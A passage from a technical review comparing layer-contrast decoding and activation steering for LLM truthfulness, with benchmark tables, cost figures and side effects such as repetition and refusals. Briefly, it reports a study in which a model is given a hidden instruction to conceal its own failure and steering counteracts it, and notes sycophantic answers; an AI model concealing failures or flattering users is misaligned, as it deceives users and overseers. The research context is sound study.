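| Llama-2-70B | Chen and colleagues | 47.1 | +7.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | *TruthFlow* | 44.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 | 32.0 | −7.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | *TruthFlow* | 52.8 | −2.0 | −5.4 | 28.1 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | *TruthFlow* | 48.0 | +2.9 | +1.4 | 32.8 | −7.6 | +2.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | *TruthFlow* | 74.4 | −1.6 | −3.3 | 47.4 | −11.2 | −0.7 |
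| Mistral-7B v0.3 | *TruthFlow* | 70.0 | +1.0 | −5.7 | 47.4 | −10.0 | −3.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | *TruthFlow* | 58.3 | +2.9 | +3.1 | 35.2 | −4.7 | +1.2 |

The methods rank in the opposite order from LLaMA-7B. DoLa has the better joint score in eight of the nine rows, and ITI has the better MC1 in eight and ties with DoLa in the remaining row.

ITI leads on MC1 mostly because it did less harm than the other methods, since it raised the score by more than a point on only two models. On Llama-2-70B, Chen and colleagues report the same figures for ITI as for the unmodified model on all seven of their TruthfulQA measures. They tuned every method on validation questions, and for ITI they apparently ended up with a shift too weak to change the results. The 13B figures for ITI are also nearly the same as the unmodified model's, so both rows effectively compare DoLa with no intervention.

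Chance could explain many of the remaining differences. In Sun's study, the judge gave two methods different verdicts on about one question in five. At that rate, a gap of about four points on 409 questions could be chance, and the gap between DoLa's and ITI's joint scores is larger than that only on Mistral-7B v0.3. On average across the six models in *TruthFlow*, DoLa raised the joint score by 0.7 points and ITI lowered it by 1.9. DoLa's lead is consistent, but the models all answered the same questions, so they aren't six independent tests.

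DoLa's large losses on MC1 are harder to attribute to chance, but they may come from the way the test was run. On Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that DoLa changed the MC1 score by +0.2, while *TruthFlow* reports a change of −7.1. A plausibility constraint that penalises unusual words in the reference answers or a poorly chosen range of layers could cause such a loss.

*TruthFlow* also tests TruthX, a steering method other than ITI, on Llama-2-7B, the one model for which TruthX's developers had released a version. TruthX raised the joint score by 4.9 points, compared with 1.2 for DoLa. It raised the truthful rate by 6.8 points but lowered MC1 by half a point.

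### Recall, reasoning and a different kind of model

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on factual questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. DoLa raised the share of exact matches in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. ITI gained more than DoLa on TriviaQA and Natural Questions with the 7B model (2.1 and 1.7 points) but had almost no effect on the larger models. The researchers tuned both methods separately for each test.

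ITI did much worse in *TruthFlow*'s test of whether steering carries over to other benchmarks. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ITI lowered the joint score from 55.4 to 46.9 on TriviaQA, from 50.4 to 38.1 on Natural Questions and from 33.9 to 16.1 on HaluEval. *TruthFlow*'s own method stayed close to the baseline on all three. The test did not include DoLa, so it gives no evidence on whether layer contrast would have transferred better. Li and colleagues had themselves said that generalisation to other datasets was the most important subject for further work on ITI.

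Steering comes out ahead on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also ran DoLa on the 3,023 commonsense and mathematics questions that they used to test USteer. Converted from percentages to numbers of correct answers, the results are:

| Model | No method | DoLa | ITI | TruthX | USteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1,303 | +21 | +63 | +38 | +80 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 2,299 | −8 | +18 | +11 | +38 |

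On the Llama model, DoLa's total combines 29 more correct answers on GSM8K with 16 fewer on AQuA, a multiple-choice mathematics test of only 254 questions. On the Qwen model, ITI leads DoLa by 26 answers, less than one percent of the questions. Both models are small, and commonsense questions and arithmetic problems don't test resistance to misconceptions, so this result doesn't contradict DoLa's better joint scores on TruthfulQA.

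Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left layer contrast out of the newest comparison, *TRACESTEER*. They tested steering on diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in several at each pass instead of writing from left to right. They argue that methods that adjust the scores for one next word don't carry over directly, because these models predict many words at once and keep only some of the predictions. Steering carries over because it can change the activations at all positions together.

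On the TruthfulQA questions, an adaptive steering method raised the joint score of LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 40.3 to 51.3. Two existing steering methods reached 42.2 and 43.4, and OSCAR, which works at decoding time, reached 43.2. Every MC1 score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 122, so the test set seems to have had only 122 questions. On MC1, the two older steering methods and OSCAR each gained one or two correct answers, too few to rank them. The adaptive method gained 26, which is too many to be due to chance, but it learned from factual target answers, and the table includes no layer-contrast method to compare it with.

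### The losses that Ranade quotes

Ranade cites three results to argue that a fixed layer contrast is unsafe across models. On TruthfulQA, DoLa lowered the joint score from 56.08 to 48.44 on GLM-4-9B and from 53.8 to 42.9 on Mistral-7B. On LongFact, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's combined score from 88.39 to 84.42.

The GLM-4 figure is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report it in their paper on ActLCD, where DoLa lowered both components, truthfulness from 64.3 to 59.2 and informativeness from 87.3 to 81.8. But GLM-4 was the only one of their five general-purpose models on which DoLa did worse than greedy decoding on TruthfulQA. DoLa gained about 13 to 14 points on Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2, and raised both components slightly on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The LongFact figure also matches their paper. The model made fewer correct claims with DoLa, although the share of its claims that were correct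 rose by half a point. The results support Ranade's claim that DoLa can fail on some models, but not the impression that it usually fails.

Ranade's Mistral baseline of 53.8 comes from the DeLTa paper, and it is harder to reconcile with the paper's other results. DeLTa's joint scores there are 65.4, 47.0 and 48.9 on three models, and its largest gain on TruthfulQA is 4.9. The baseline doesn't fit the score of 65.4, which is more than 11 points higher, and it fits 47.0 or 48.9 only if DeLTa did worse than plain decoding on Mistral. The figure should carry little weight until someone repeats the test.

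### Why the tables disagree

*TruthFlow* and Zhang, Chen and colleagues both tested DoLa on the same versions of Mistral and Gemma. Both calculated the joint score by multiplying the truthful and informative rates:

| Model | Tested in | Judge | No method | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | *TruthFlow* | GPT-4 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 37.9 | 51.8 |
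| Gemma-2-9B-it | *TruthFlow* | GPT-4 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 41.8 |

The unmodified models' scores differ by 30 points or more between the two papers, more than twice DoLa's largest gain. *TruthFlow* used half of the questions, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Much of the gap comes from how often answers were judged informative, which for Mistral was 98 percent of the time in *TruthFlow*'s test and 65 percent in the other. Different prompts probably explain this better than different judges, because a prompt can encourage a model to decline to answer.

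The prompt also affects how much DoLa appears to help. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, DoLa raised informativeness by 13 points on Mistral and 16 on Gemma, about twice as much as it raised truthfulness. In *TruthFlow*'s test, Mistral's informativeness was already near its maximum, and DoLa gained one point, compared with 14 on the same model in the other paper.

Unequal tuning adds another distortion. The new method wins overall in each of the five later papers compared here, and some of the winners do much worse when another group tests them. Two of them reappear as rivals in *TruthFlow*:

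| Method | Chat model and score | Change in its own paper | Change in *TruthFlow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear ITI | Llama-2-7B, MC1 | +16.7 | −0.7 |
| Activation Decoding | Llama-2-7B, joint | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Activation Decoding | Llama-2-13B, joint | +4.8 | −2.0 |

Hoscilowicz and colleagues put example questions in the prompt and chose settings by their TruthfulQA scores, which may explain much of the difference for non-linear ITI. Activation Decoding lost ten points in joint score on Llama-3-8B, a model the method's developers had not tested.

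This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know which settings matter in their own method and try many of them, but often run a rival with the settings in its published code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, for instance, took DoLa from a standard software library and gave it the same choice between two ranges of layers as their own method, ActLCD. But they also trained a controller for ActLCD and chose its rewards by experiment. Chen and colleagues treated the methods more equally by tuning the rivals on validation questions too. DoLa finished only 0.6 to 2.3 points behind their method on the joint score. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, it finished 1.6 to 8.9 points behind ActLCD on Llama-3.1, GLM-4, Mistral and Gemma-2.

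### What ranking survives

Whether layer contrast or steering does better in these comparisons depends on the particular method, test and set-up. DoLa slightly outperformed ITI on written TruthfulQA answers from chat models, but TruthX beat DoLa on the one model where both were tested, and ITI beat DoLa on the reasoning tests. Results for the same model differ more between papers than between methods.

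The evidence that DoLa outperforms expert-amateur contrast is somewhat stronger, at least for joint scores on the larger LLaMA models, where DoLa scored 6 to 12 points higher. But that result comes from one paper by DoLa's developers, and the two methods were one point apart in Sun's test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

A fair comparison would fix the following before anyone looked at the test questions:

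- **The prompt.** Each model would get the prompt with which it does best unaided, so that no method earns credit for repairing a bad one.
- **The tuning budget.** Every method would get the same labelled questions and the same number of trial settings. One of those settings would be "off", since the validation data may favour no intervention.
- **The score.** Researchers would name one main measure, one judge and one set of judging instructions. They would count answers that are both truthful and informative instead of multiplying two rates.
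- **The transfer test.** They would carry the chosen settings unchanged to a second benchmark. Chen and colleagues did this for Activation Decoding, and Ranade used one setting for all 15 models and counted the losses as well as the average gain.
- **The number of questions.** If two methods get different verdicts on one question in five, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Detecting a true difference of two points would take well over 1,900 questions, so TruthfulQA alone is too small to separate methods as close as DoLa and ITI are on most chat models.

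## Labels, tuning data and computing cost

DoLa and ITI score so similarly on most chat models that a developer may choose between them by how much labelled data and computation each needs. Both methods use labelled questions, and DoLa's best settings also change from test to test. This weakens the usual argument that DoLa's gains should carry over to new questions better than ITI's because DoLa trains nothing, while ITI fits a vector to labelled answers.

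### What each method needs before use

Huang grades methods by how much preparation they need. At T0, developers use existing components as they are. At T1, they calibrate something on examples, such as a threshold. At T2, they train a small helper, such as a probe, and at T3 they change the model itself. Huang puts ITI at T2 and DoLa at T1, because DoLa's developers picked its range of candidate layers on validation questions. All 44 core studies in the review are at T0 or T1, and 12 of them needed calibration.

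DoLa is label-free except that it uses validation answers to choose which range of layers to search. Chuang and colleagues also tried skipping that choice and letting the divergence rule search all the even-numbered early layers. On TruthfulQA, this gave an average MC1 of 30.5 percent across the four sizes of LLaMA, compared with 30.7 with the chosen range and 29.1 without DoLa. The average MC3 was 31.2, compared with 33.8 with the chosen range. Using labels therefore raised MC1 by only 0.2 points and MC3 by 2.6.

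Li and colleagues write that ITI can find its directions with as few as 40 labelled samples. Each sample is a question with about seven reference answers, so the method learns from roughly 300 labelled answers. Choosing the number of heads and the strength took another 41 or so questions, for a total of 81. LLaMA-7B's joint score was no higher with labels from half of the questions than with labels from 5 percent.

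Newer steering methods often start from the same labels. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) computes its steering vector from TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers. It uses a tenth of the benchmark, half to find the vector and half to test it. That leaves about 41 test questions, too few to detect a gain much smaller than 15 points.

Contrastive decoding with a deliberately misled amateur model takes more preparation than ITI if the amateur is fine-tuned, because that requires a collection of false statements and a training run. Misleading the amateur with a prompt takes almost no preparation. Contrastive decoding sometimes needs labels, as in ActLCD, which trains its controller on labelled words, and steering can work without labelled answers, as in USteer.

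### From TruthfulQA to other tests

Li and colleagues applied ITI to three other benchmarks, keeping the directions, heads and strength they had found on TruthfulQA. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question and checked whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability. The third benchmark, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Hoscilowicz and colleagues later took ITI from TruthfulQA to MMLU and to two sets of science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA, using Llama-2-7B. The table gives percentages correct:

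| Model | Test | No steering | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 38.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | ARC | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | OpenBookQA | 27.3 | 30.5 |

LLaMA-7B improved on all three tests, which suggests that ITI's directions capture something beyond the wording of TruthfulQA. On Natural Questions, however, steering only raised the model from below chance to about chance, which is 50 percent with two candidate answers. Llama-2-7B did not show the gain on MMLU.

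Hoscilowicz and colleagues also seem to have used different ITI settings for each test. They report how far ITI shifts the model's predictions on ordinary web text, which should be the same for every test if the setting is the same. The shift was 0.12 for ARC, 0.04 for MMLU and 0.40 for OpenBookQA. The MMLU shift was too small to change the score much, and the gain on OpenBookQA may depend on tuning for that test.

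ITI has transferred badly when the model writes its own answers. In the *TruthFlow* test, it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's joint score by 8.5 to 17.8 points on three other benchmarks. A shift that makes LLaMA-7B rank a true answer slightly higher can evidently still make another model's written answers worse.

DoLa reuses a range of layers on new questions or, in its simpler version, one fixed layer, rather than a direction. The best fixed layer can change even within a single benchmark. It differed between two samples of GSM8K questions for LLaMA-7B, and for LLaMA-65B it was layer 36 on one half of TruthfulQA and layer 72 on the other. The best range is more stable, and was the same for both halves of TruthfulQA at every model size. Chuang and colleagues also used GSM8K questions to choose the range for StrategyQA, and DoLa still improved results on StrategyQA. But no single range is best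 for both questions about misconceptions and arithmetic problems.

Yu and colleagues took the layer range that worked best for DoLa on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and used it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, StrategyQA and GSM8K, with three instruction-tuned Llama models. Across the 12 combinations of model and test, DoLa beat greedy decoding in six, tied in two and lost in four, with changes from −2.0 to +1.5 points. When they chose the range separately for each test, DoLa beat greedy decoding in nine of the 12, but its largest gain was still 1.5 points.

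These results support a weak version of the claim that label-free decoding transfers better. A badly matched range lowered DoLa's score by at most two points in Yu and colleagues' tests, while ITI lost up to 17.8 points on new questions. The comparison is loose because the models and scores differ. DoLa's losses are also small partly because it changes little on these tests, so they are limited evidence that it transfers well. A proper test would tune both methods on one benchmark and run them unchanged on another, with the same model. Sun's study comes close, but it chose the best of seven DoLa settings using the test questions themselves.

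### Whether one direction serves many kinds of question

ITI would transfer well if a model represented truth along one direction for every subject. Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction to statements about cities and tested it on Spanish vocabulary, and their results gave some reason to think that models do this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with those of a classifier given only the wording of each statement. On most of the datasets, that classifier does little better than guessing, so the probes must be detecting more than wording.

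Transfer from statements of the form "X is larger than Y" to statements with "smaller than" looks worse. A wording classifier trained on the first set scores 0 percent on the second, presumably because it learns that statements beginning with a large number tend to be true, which is the wrong rule for the second set. The difference-of-means probe for LLaMA-2-13B scored 7 percent on the same transfer, almost as if it had learned the same rule. The probe for the 70B model scored 55 percent, close to guessing.

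A direction can also reverse from one layer to another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. From layer 4, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on the simple statements, but at layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A developer who chose the steering layer by its accuracy on one set of statements could therefore pick a direction that points the wrong way on another.

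The more realistic tests use answers that a model has written itself. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on seven question sets. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge, but largely failed to transfer between these sets and biology or mathematics. The probe directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and most other pairs scored below 0.5.

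Training on more subjects did not solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the sets and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy still dropped substantially. Building the seventh direction as a weighted sum of the other six also worked poorly.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, found that a probe trained on any one of five types of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and logical inferences, transferred well to the other four. The probes failed on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so a general truth direction exists.

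The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. The general probe in Ying and colleagues' study was trained on examples from every domain, including the sycophantic answers. Azizian and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all seven sets did nearly as well as seven separate ones. Neither study found a direction that works reliably on a kind of question missing from its training data. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) similarly found that thirty labelled examples from the target dataset generally worked better than the full training set of a different one.

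Ying and colleagues also tried steering, and their result is the strongest evidence against using one vector for all questions. Shifting activations along a domain-specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while using the general direction made performance slightly worse. The model's later layers may therefore not use a direction that a probe can use in every domain. If this holds more widely, a developer who steers toward truth needs labelled examples from each subject that matters and a way to recognise the subject of a new question.

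Instruction tuning may add to the difficulty. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Directions fitted to factual statements are therefore unlikely to stop a chat model from agreeing with a user's mistake.

### Time and memory

Chuang and colleagues timed DoLa by having each LLaMA model write 50 word pieces in answer to every TruthfulQA question, one question at a time. They give no such timings for expert-amateur contrast, but adding LLaMA-7B's time to that of the larger model gives a rough estimate, assuming that the two models take turns. Times are in milliseconds per word piece, with the ratio to ordinary decoding in brackets:

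| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | LLaMA-7B as amateur (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 45.4 | 48.0 (1.06) | |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 83.1 (1.08) | 122.7 (1.59) |
| LLaMA-33B | 146.7 | 156.7 (1.07) | 192.1 (1.31) |
| LLaMA-65B | 321.6 | 324.9 (1.01) | 367.0 (1.14) |

Running the expert and the amateur in parallel on separate processors would avoid most of the delay, but it would not reduce the hardware needed. LLaMA-7B takes up 12.9 gigabytes, so loading it as the amateur adds about 52 percent to the memory needed for the 13B model, 23 percent for the 33B model and 10 percent for the 65B model. DoLa added about 0.15 gigabytes, or roughly 1 percent, to the peak memory of LLaMA-7B.

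DoLa was slower in Yu and colleagues' test, which ran on a newer graphics processor. Greedy decoding wrote 35.8 word pieces per second and DoLa wrote 30.8, so DoLa took 1.16 times as long per piece. Vocabulary size may explain part of the difference. An early readout multiplies an activation by one list of numbers for every word piece in the vocabulary. For LLaMA-7B, that is 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million multiplications, roughly 2 percent of the 7 billion or so the model needs per word piece. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary four times as large, so one readout takes about 6.5 percent as much work as the model itself, and DoLa needs eight readouts when it searches the upper half of the layers.

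SLED reads out all the layers, about four times as many as DoLa in that setting, and then adjusts the scores once. If the added time grew in proportion to the number of layers read, DoLa's 6 percent slowdown on LLaMA-7B would become about 23 percent for SLED. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, since a GPU can compute many readouts together. PruneCD runs most of the model's layers twice, but it processes the full and shortened models as a batch of two. It generated 33.7 tokens per second, which was faster than DoLa. Yu and colleagues caution that memory use could become noticeable with very large batches.

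An amateur fine-tuned to hallucinate is as large as the expert, so it roughly doubles the computation and memory. A prompted amateur uses the expert's parameters, which avoids most of the extra memory, but the model still processes every word twice.

ITI adds almost no computation per word, because the shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector, however many heads it shifts. For LLaMA-7B, that means at most 4,096 additions in each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 in all, compared with billions of multiplications in the model. Most of the extra computation comes earlier, when the developer searches for which heads to shift and how strongly. Adaptive methods such as USteer lose part of this advantage because they do extra work while the model generates text.

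### Access and software support

A developer who can only send text to a model and read its replies can't use any of these methods as designed. Contrasting a model with a separate amateur model requires both models' scores for every candidate word, and the two must share a vocabulary. DoLa and SLED require the activations of intermediate layers and the model's final output step. Steering requires a way to change activations while the model runs. In practice, this mostly limits layer contrast and steering to developers who use models with published parameters and companies that run their own models.

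ITI can work without special software. Li and colleagues wrote its shifts into a model's bias terms, which are fixed numbers that layers add to their outputs, and published a Llama-2-7B chat model edited this way. This doesn't work for adaptive steering, because its shifts change as the model writes.

DoLa has become less convenient to use in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models. In version 4.56, the DoLa code moved from the library to a separate repository, and users must now explicitly allow it to run. The code also averages the divergences over all the questions in a batch and picks one layer for the whole batch, so the answer to a question can depend on which other questions are in its batch.

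Steering is harder in software that serves models to many users at once. According to *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), such programs save time and memory by switching off features that researchers rely on during development. The paper describes a plug-in that restores access to activations in vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The plug-in's repository, *vLLM Hook*, lists activation steering among its uses. A second add-on, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, lets users send steering vectors with their requests. *EasySteer* (2025), also built on vLLM, reports running 5.5 to 11.4 times as fast as earlier steering software. With these tools, a developer can steer a model in regular use without rewriting the serving program.

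The table sets out the requirements. Time is a multiple of ordinary decoding, and the figures for separate amateurs are estimates.

| Method | Preparation | Time per word | Extra memory | Access while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller amateur | choice of amateur and contrast strength | 1.14–1.59 | 10–52% | output scores of both models |
| Amateur fine-tuned to hallucinate | false statements and a training run | about 2 | about 100% | output scores of both models |
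| DoLa | labelled questions to pick a layer range, 2–4 trial runs | 1.01–1.16 | about 1% | early readouts |
| SLED | choice of step size and number of words to adjust | probably above DoLa | probably above DoLa | early readouts |
| PruneCD | labelled questions to pick the layers to skip | 1.06 | small for small batches | control over which layers run |
| ITI | about 300 labelled answers, a search over heads and strength | about 1 | almost none | activations, or none after editing the parameters |

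## Repetition, refusals and lost fluency in long answers

A method can add little computation and still make a model's writing worse. TruthfulQA reveals little of this damage, because its answers are usually a sentence long and its judges score only truthfulness and informativeness. In a long answer, a method intervenes at hundreds of words, most of which state no fact, and every word it changes becomes part of the text the model continues.

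### What subtraction does to easy words

Layer contrast favors words whose probability rises between the early layer and the last one. A word that already has a high probability at every layer gets no boost, however well it fits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final layer gives "the" 0.50 and "its" 0.12 as the next word, and that the early layer gives them 0.60 and 0.02. The ratios are 0.83 and 6, so DoLa picks "its" with a probability of 88 percent. The plausibility constraint doesn't exclude "its", because "its" has more than a tenth of the top word's probability. One such swap is harmless, but a paragraph contains dozens of these words, and many swaps in a row can damage its grammar.

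Chuang and colleagues worried that DoLa could make text less grammatical, since it plays down the linguistic knowledge of the lower layers, but they did not see ungrammatical paragraphs in practice. They asked GPT-4 to ignore factual accuracy and rate the grammar and cohesion of answers to 80 chatbot questions from 1 to 10. DoLa raised the average from 6.44 to 6.96 for LLaMA-7B, from 7.06 to 7.98 for the 13B model and from 6.89 to 7.84 for the 33B model. The 65B model's average stayed at about 8.0.

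Those gains may come from the plausibility constraint rather than the contrast. The models wrote these answers by random sampling, which the constraint improved on its own in Yin and colleagues' tests. Chuang and colleagues also noticed that DoLa's detailed answers were sometimes less relevant to the question.

With DoLa, models were more likely to repeat sentences they had already written, especially in long chains of reasoning. Contrasting with a smaller model has the opposite effect, because a small model repeats itself even more readily than a large one, so subtracting its scores discourages repetition. DoLa instead subtracts the prediction of an earlier layer in the same model, and for long answers it picks that layer from the lowest range. In Chuang and colleagues' readouts, predictions for words copied from the question matched the final prediction only from the middle layers on. The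 subtracted prediction therefore probably comes from before the copying, so a copied word gets a high ratio of final to early-layer probability, just as a recalled name does. Once the model is more than 91 percent sure of the next word in a repeated sentence, DoLa's constraint on candidate words leaves no alternative and the loop continues.

To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty of 1.2, a technique that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its usual form, the penalty divides the score of any word already in the text by 1.2 if the score is positive and multiplies it by 1.2 if it is negative. Chuang and colleagues tried several strengths on StrategyQA and GSM8K. The penalty improved DoLa's results but worsened those of ordinary decoding. It helped expert-amateur contrast slightly, but that method still did worse than ordinary decoding.

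Part of the difference may come from scale. Ordinary scores can be large, and reducing a score from 18 to 15 makes a word 20 times less probable relative to a new word. DoLa's log ratios are smaller, and reducing one from 3 to 2.5 makes the word only 1.6 times less probable. The same penalty therefore suppresses repeated words much more in ordinary decoding, which matters in arithmetic because solutions have to repeat numbers. DoLa's gains on reasoning tests in 2023 came from layer contrast and the penalty together.

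### How contrast turns into caution

Expert-amateur contrast has a different side effect: it makes the model decline to answer some questions. The table shows how often each LLaMA model replied "I have no comment" on TruthfulQA, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur. The last three columns give the share of the remaining answers that were truthful, calculated from the published rates assuming every refusal was counted as truthful. All figures are percentages.

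| Model | Refusals, ordinary | Refusals, 7B amateur | Refusals, DoLa | Other answers truthful, ordinary | 7B amateur | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 6.7 | 20.3 | 2.1 | 34 | 44 | 48 |
| LLaMA-33B | 38.1 | 62.7 | 8.2 | 39 | 50 | 53 |
| LLaMA-65B | 19.1 | 44.6 | 4.8 | 38 | 55 | 52 |

Chuang and colleagues suspect that the prompt causes the refusals. It includes "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and the 33B expert follows instructions better than the 7B amateur, so the subtraction amplifies the instruction's effect. Suppose both models give the first word of a real answer a probability of 0.30, while the first word of the refusal has a probability of 0.10 under the expert and 0.02 under the amateur. Under ordinary decoding, the answer's first word is three times as likely as the refusal's. In the general form of contrastive decoding, a contrast of strength s multiplies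 the refusal's relative probability by 5 to the power of s, so the refusal becomes more likely once s passes about 0.68.

When the models did answer, contrast with the 7B amateur made them truthful about as often as DoLa did. That comparison may favor the amateur, though, because a model that declines most questions may answer mainly the easy ones. DoLa instead reduced refusals. On LLaMA-33B, it replaced many refusals with claims, some of them false, and the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. This is worse for users who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

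Sun varied the strength of expert-amateur contrast on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The row for 0.5 comes from the main comparison of methods. Figures are percentages:

| Strength | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 | 76 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 93 | 42 | 40 |

Raising the contrast strength from 0.5 to 2.0 did not increase truthfulness, but it raised the share of truthful, uninformative answers from 36 to 53 percent. Stronger contrast thus made this model more cautious without making it more accurate. The weakest setting had a joint score of 66, seven points above greedy decoding in the main comparison. Sun's main table lists only the 0.5 setting, so it may understate the method. If the sweep used the same 100 questions, however, the seven-point lead could be chance.

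### Why a fixed vector builds up

ITI adds its shift once at every new word, so its direct effect is the same at word 10 as at word 300. The indirect effect grows, because attention heads in later layers copy from earlier positions that ITI has already shifted. If the question is 100 words long and a head copies equally from every word so far, 9 percent of what it copies comes from shifted positions after 10 words of the answer, and 75 percent after 300. The steered words also become part of the model's input, so one hedging phrase makes another more likely.

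Li and colleagues measured the disturbance with cross-entropy on ordinary web text. For each word of a human-written passage, they took the probability that the steered model gave to the actual next word, and averaged the negative logarithms. Raising e to this average gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The table gives both measures without and with ITI:

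| Model | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, labels from half of the questions | 2.16 → 2.41 | 8.7 → 11.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, labels from 5% of the questions | 2.16 → 2.48 | 8.7 → 11.9 |
| Alpaca | 2.56 → 2.92 | 12.9 → 18.5 |
| Vicuna | 2.63 → 3.36 | 13.9 → 28.8 |

Li and colleagues call the increase relatively low, which is fair for LLaMA-7B, but perplexity doubled for Vicuna, whose truthful share reached 88.6 percent. A random direction raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy only to 2.19 at the same nominal strength, so most of the disturbance comes from the truthful direction. The measure tests how well the steered model predicts human text, so it misses any damage that accumulates in text the model writes itself.

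Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness in written answers, because a strongly steered model declines more questions. They advise users who are very worried about false replies to choose a high steering strength, and users who also want helpful replies to find a lower one by trial and error.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering over whole conversations. They studied honesty and compassion rather than factual recall, but their fixed vector works much as ITI's does. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a hidden instruction either to conceal its own failure or to be dismissive toward someone in distress, and used steering to counteract it. A second copy of the model played the user for five turns in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test.

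The fixed vector restored both traits but caused the most repetition of the three steering methods tested. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4 percent to about 18 percent by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. In the honesty test, that share stayed below 5 percent, but the model reused more sentences from its earlier replies. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation grows, though to a lesser degree. Stronger compassion steering also lengthened single replies from about 360 word pieces to about 1,000.

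### Loss of capability as strength grows

The same vectors also reduced the model's score on the MMLU exam questions, which was 82.2 percent without steering. The fixed honesty vector lowered it by about 13 points and the compassion vector by about 7. At high strengths, the compassion vector pushed the score below 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among four options. Steering does not always reduce capability, since ITI slightly raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score.

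Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asked how strong steering can be before the loss in performance becomes unacceptable. He used contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference between mean activations to the model's running state at one layer. He steered four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including hallucination, which makes 56 combinations. For each one, he chose the most effective strength whose estimated loss on three general tests stayed within a limit, then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions.

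| Allowed loss on the general tests | Combinations with a usable strength | Of those, still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

The behavioural effects carried over well to new questions, so most failures came from lost capability. The limit on that loss protected only the tests that Raj had included in it. At the settings chosen for a three-point loss, accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent. However, the GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were clearly larger than chance would explain.

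Raj steered models both toward and away from hallucination. On 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, steering moved the models in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, but it did not do so in freely written answers. A judge model that did not know which answers were steered rated hallucination in those answers from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering away from hallucination did not reduce it. When Raj steered Llama-3.1-8B toward hallucination or away from refusal, some replies reached the 4,096-token limit without ending.

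### Counting claims in long answers

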